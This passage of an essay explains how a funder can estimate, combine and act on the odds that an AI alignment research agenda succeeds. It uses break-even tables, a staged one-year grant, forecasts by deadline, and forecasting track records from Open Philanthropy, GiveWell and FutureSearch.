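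A funder can find out how much information people share by asking each of them what the others will say. *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* proposes asking each person for their own estimate and a guess at everyone else's average. Someone whose two answers differ presumably thinks she knows something the others don't. *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* uses the same two answers to decide how much weight to give each person, and reports better results than existing methods in simulations and experiments. These formulas are for crowds, so with three people it's simpler to ask the critic what she knows that the advocate doesn't.

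### Whether the decision changes

Suppose the same money would pay for a practical safety project with an 80 percent chance of success. The agenda is the better choice if its chance of success is above 80 percent divided by V, where V is the value of the agenda's success divided by the value of the project's success.

| V | Break-even chance | At 1% (critic) | At 3.2% (geometric mean) | At 4.7% (average) | At 10% (advocate) |
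|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8% | Fund | Fund | Fund | Fund |
| 20 | 4% | Don't fund | Don't fund | Fund | Fund |
| 5 | 16% | Don't fund | Don't fund | Don't fund | Don't fund |

If V is 100 or 5, the funder can stop arguing about the odds, because the critic's and the advocate's numbers both lead to the same decision. His time is better spent checking V, which is probably at least as uncertain as the odds. If V is 20, the decision depends on which averaging method he uses, which suggests that he doesn't know enough to commit the whole grant.

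In that case he may do better to pay for one year. Say the first year costs a quarter of the grant and has a 20 percent chance of producing an important intermediate result. He would put the agenda's odds at 13 percent if it does and 0.75 percent if it doesn't, which averages to the same 3.2 percent. If the result doesn't arrive, he gives the remaining three-quarters of the money to the practical project and gets three-quarters of its benefit. Counting the practical project's success as 1, his options are worth:

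- The whole grant to the agenda: 0.032 × 20 = 0.64
- The whole grant to the practical project: 0.8
- One year of the agenda, then a decision: 0.2 × (0.13 × 20) + 0.8 × (0.75 × 0.8) = 1.0

The one-year grant is the best of the three, even though the odds of success are below the break-even point. Choosing it also settles most of the procedure's last step. The funder can write that his estimate is 3.2 percent, that it will rise to 13 percent if the result arrives by the end of 2027 and otherwise fall below 1 percent, and that he'll reconsider sooner if the deadline moves.

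All this assumes the agenda would stop without his money. If other donors would step in, he should count only the chance of success that his money adds. For this reason, FutureSearch asks for a forecast at zero dollars as well as at the full amount. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* adds that a donor's decision to fund a project is itself a sign that the project is promising, so comparing funded projects with unfunded ones would exaggerate the effect of the money.

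A researcher thinking of joining can treat her first year the same way, if she could return to her old work afterwards. She needs an estimate of how much she would add, which may be very different from the agenda's overall odds. A reporter has no threshold to apply and doesn't need a combined figure. It's more useful to give readers the advocate's number, along with the event it refers to, the date and the advocate's role, and then a critic's number for the same event.

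### Asking an advocate for more than one number

The funder can learn much more by asking the advocate for her chance of success by each of several dates than by relying on her 10 percent alone. He can then combine her answers with his own view of when the deadline will fall.

| By the end of | Advocate's chance of success by then | Funder's chance that this is the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2% | 40% |
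| 2029 | 6% | 40% |
| 2031 | 10% | 20% |

This gives 5.2 percent (0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.2 × 10). He has nearly halved her estimate without disputing anything she knows about the research. He would have to adjust the critic's figure and the outside record in the same way before combining them again.

Next, he can ask her how likely each intermediate result is, and how likely the agenda would be to succeed with and without it. Suppose she gives a 40 percent chance to a result due next year, and puts the chance of final success at 22 percent with it and 2 percent without it. These figures are consistent with her overall estimate of 10 percent (0.4 × 22 + 0.6 × 2). Figures of 11.5 and 9 percent would be too, but then the result would hardly test the agenda.

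In a 2023 pilot by the Federation of American Scientists and the forecasting site Metaculus, reviewers answered questions of this kind about real proposals. Wu (2024), in *Predicting Progress*, reports that 20 experts each reviewed one of five life science proposals, estimating the probability that the project would reach each of two milestones and the impact if it did. Reviewers liked having to judge a project's chance of success separately from its importance, since people who expect a project to fail tend to rate its importance lower too. Some felt they were guessing, mainly because the proposals didn't describe their methods in enough detail. The pilot showed that reviewers can use this way of reviewing, but it had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether it picks better projects.

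The funder should also ask the advocate which result would make her end the project, and how likely that result is within a year. If she can't name one, he'll have to set his own stopping point before he pays.

Finally, he can ask her to bet or to publish a dated forecast. A bet on an intermediate result is more practical than one on final success because it pays out sooner. For a public forecast, a good model is the form Open Philanthropy gave its staff, which had the sentence "With X% confidence I predict that…" to complete, a place for a date, and space to score the answer later.

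### What funders have learned from doing this

Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports how those forecasts turned out. Open Philanthropy had scored 743 predictions about its grants. Their average Brier score was 0.217, a little better than the 0.25 it would have received by always predicting 50 percent. Staff were reasonably well calibrated except when they were more than 90 percent sure, though only eight of the scored predictions were that confident. Most forecasts took seconds or minutes to make, and the people who made them usually scored them too.

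*Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, covers 198 forecasts with known results. GiveWell found that it and the organisations it funds were often too optimistic about timelines. Sometimes it couldn't score a forecast because it hadn't done the necessary analysis by the due date. For example, it gave a 60 percent chance that an updated estimate, due by April 2023, would show a water programme meeting a cost-effectiveness target, but it didn't update the estimate in time. A funder who writes down what would change their mind should therefore also name someone to check.

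At both organisations, unlikely events happened somewhat more often than forecast. Open Philanthropy's predictions of 10 percent or less averaged 6 percent, and 12 percent of them came true. GiveWell's predictions between 10 and 20 percent averaged 17 percent, and 25 percent of them came true. This is a reason not to automatically reduce every low estimate. But the forecasts were mostly about things like hiring, campaign results and programme costs, so they don't show that 3 percent is too low for solving a hard research problem.

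GiveWell (2025) came closer to the full procedure when it tried to forecast cuts to American health aid. It collected estimates from 11 outside experts, 25 superforecasters, its own staff and contributors on Metaculus. Even with these estimates, it concluded that large cuts were plausible but that nobody could forecast them with any confidence, and it treated the estimates as one of many pieces of information.

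FutureSearch's study is the most relevant to alignment. One of its 18 proposals was Abram Demski's work on how an agent can trust its successors, the same broad problem that MIRI studied. The forecasting tool estimated a 22 percent chance that two safety organisations or researchers would adopt the work by the end of 2028 if the donor gave nothing, and 33 percent if the donor gave the full $144,000. Adoption is far easier than solving alignment. FutureSearch also sells the tool, and nobody can score most of the study's forecasts until the end of 2028.

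*AI Safety Research Futarchy*, a startup's proposal, also uses measures that can be checked fairly soon, such as whether a project produces a paper within nine months and whether a forum post about it gets 50 upvotes. The startup planned to pick the projects with the best average forecasts and cancel all bets on the rest. When a reader asked whether it would choose some projects at random, it declined, so it will have few low-rated projects to compare with the ones the traders liked. Another reader worried that if this method became common, researchers would start writing for upvotes.

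### Common mistakes

The most basic mistake is to use an estimate of extinction or takeover as the odds that an agenda will succeed. Such an estimate is usually attributed to a person but not tied to a project. A quick way to tell the two apart is to consider how good news about the research would change the number. Odds of success should rise, while an extinction estimate should fall or stay the same. *Returning to ARC*, for example, gives several percentages, but only the 10 percent is ARC's stated odds of success.

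People also discount twice for the same bias. Suppose the funder lowers the advocate's 10 percent to 4 because advocates are optimistic, and then combines it with the record and the critic's estimate. He gets 2.3 percent, instead of the 3.2 he would have got from her original number. If he included the record to correct for her optimism, he has now corrected for it twice. The same thing happens if she had already lowered her own number, so he should ask for her estimate before any allowance for bias. In a written explanation, this mistake appears as the same reason given at two stages. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* seems to contain an example. The estimate for the research lab Transluce is based mainly on AI companies' reluctance to name outside toolmakers in public documents, and the forecaster then slightly lowers the fully funded figure for the same reason. For another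 organisation, Forethought, the forecaster left the estimate unchanged because it already accounted for a similar obstacle.

A table of success odds that omits deadlines can rank research agendas in the wrong order. For example, an agenda with a 20 percent chance of success by the end of 2040 has only about a 6 percent chance by the end of 2030, assuming a constant yearly rate from the end of 2026. It is therefore less likely to succeed by then than an agenda with a 10 percent chance by the end of 2030.

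Funders can easily mistake a missing estimate for a low one. Kosoy and Gao have given no odds for their programmes, so a funder who sorts a spreadsheet by probability may find them at the bottom or leave them out. FutureSearch excluded some proposals, such as a community space and a debate show, because its question about adoption didn't suit them. A donor who saw only the final list could think these proposals had scored badly. When an advocate has given no number, the funder should use the outside estimate with a wide range, and then ask the advocate for one.
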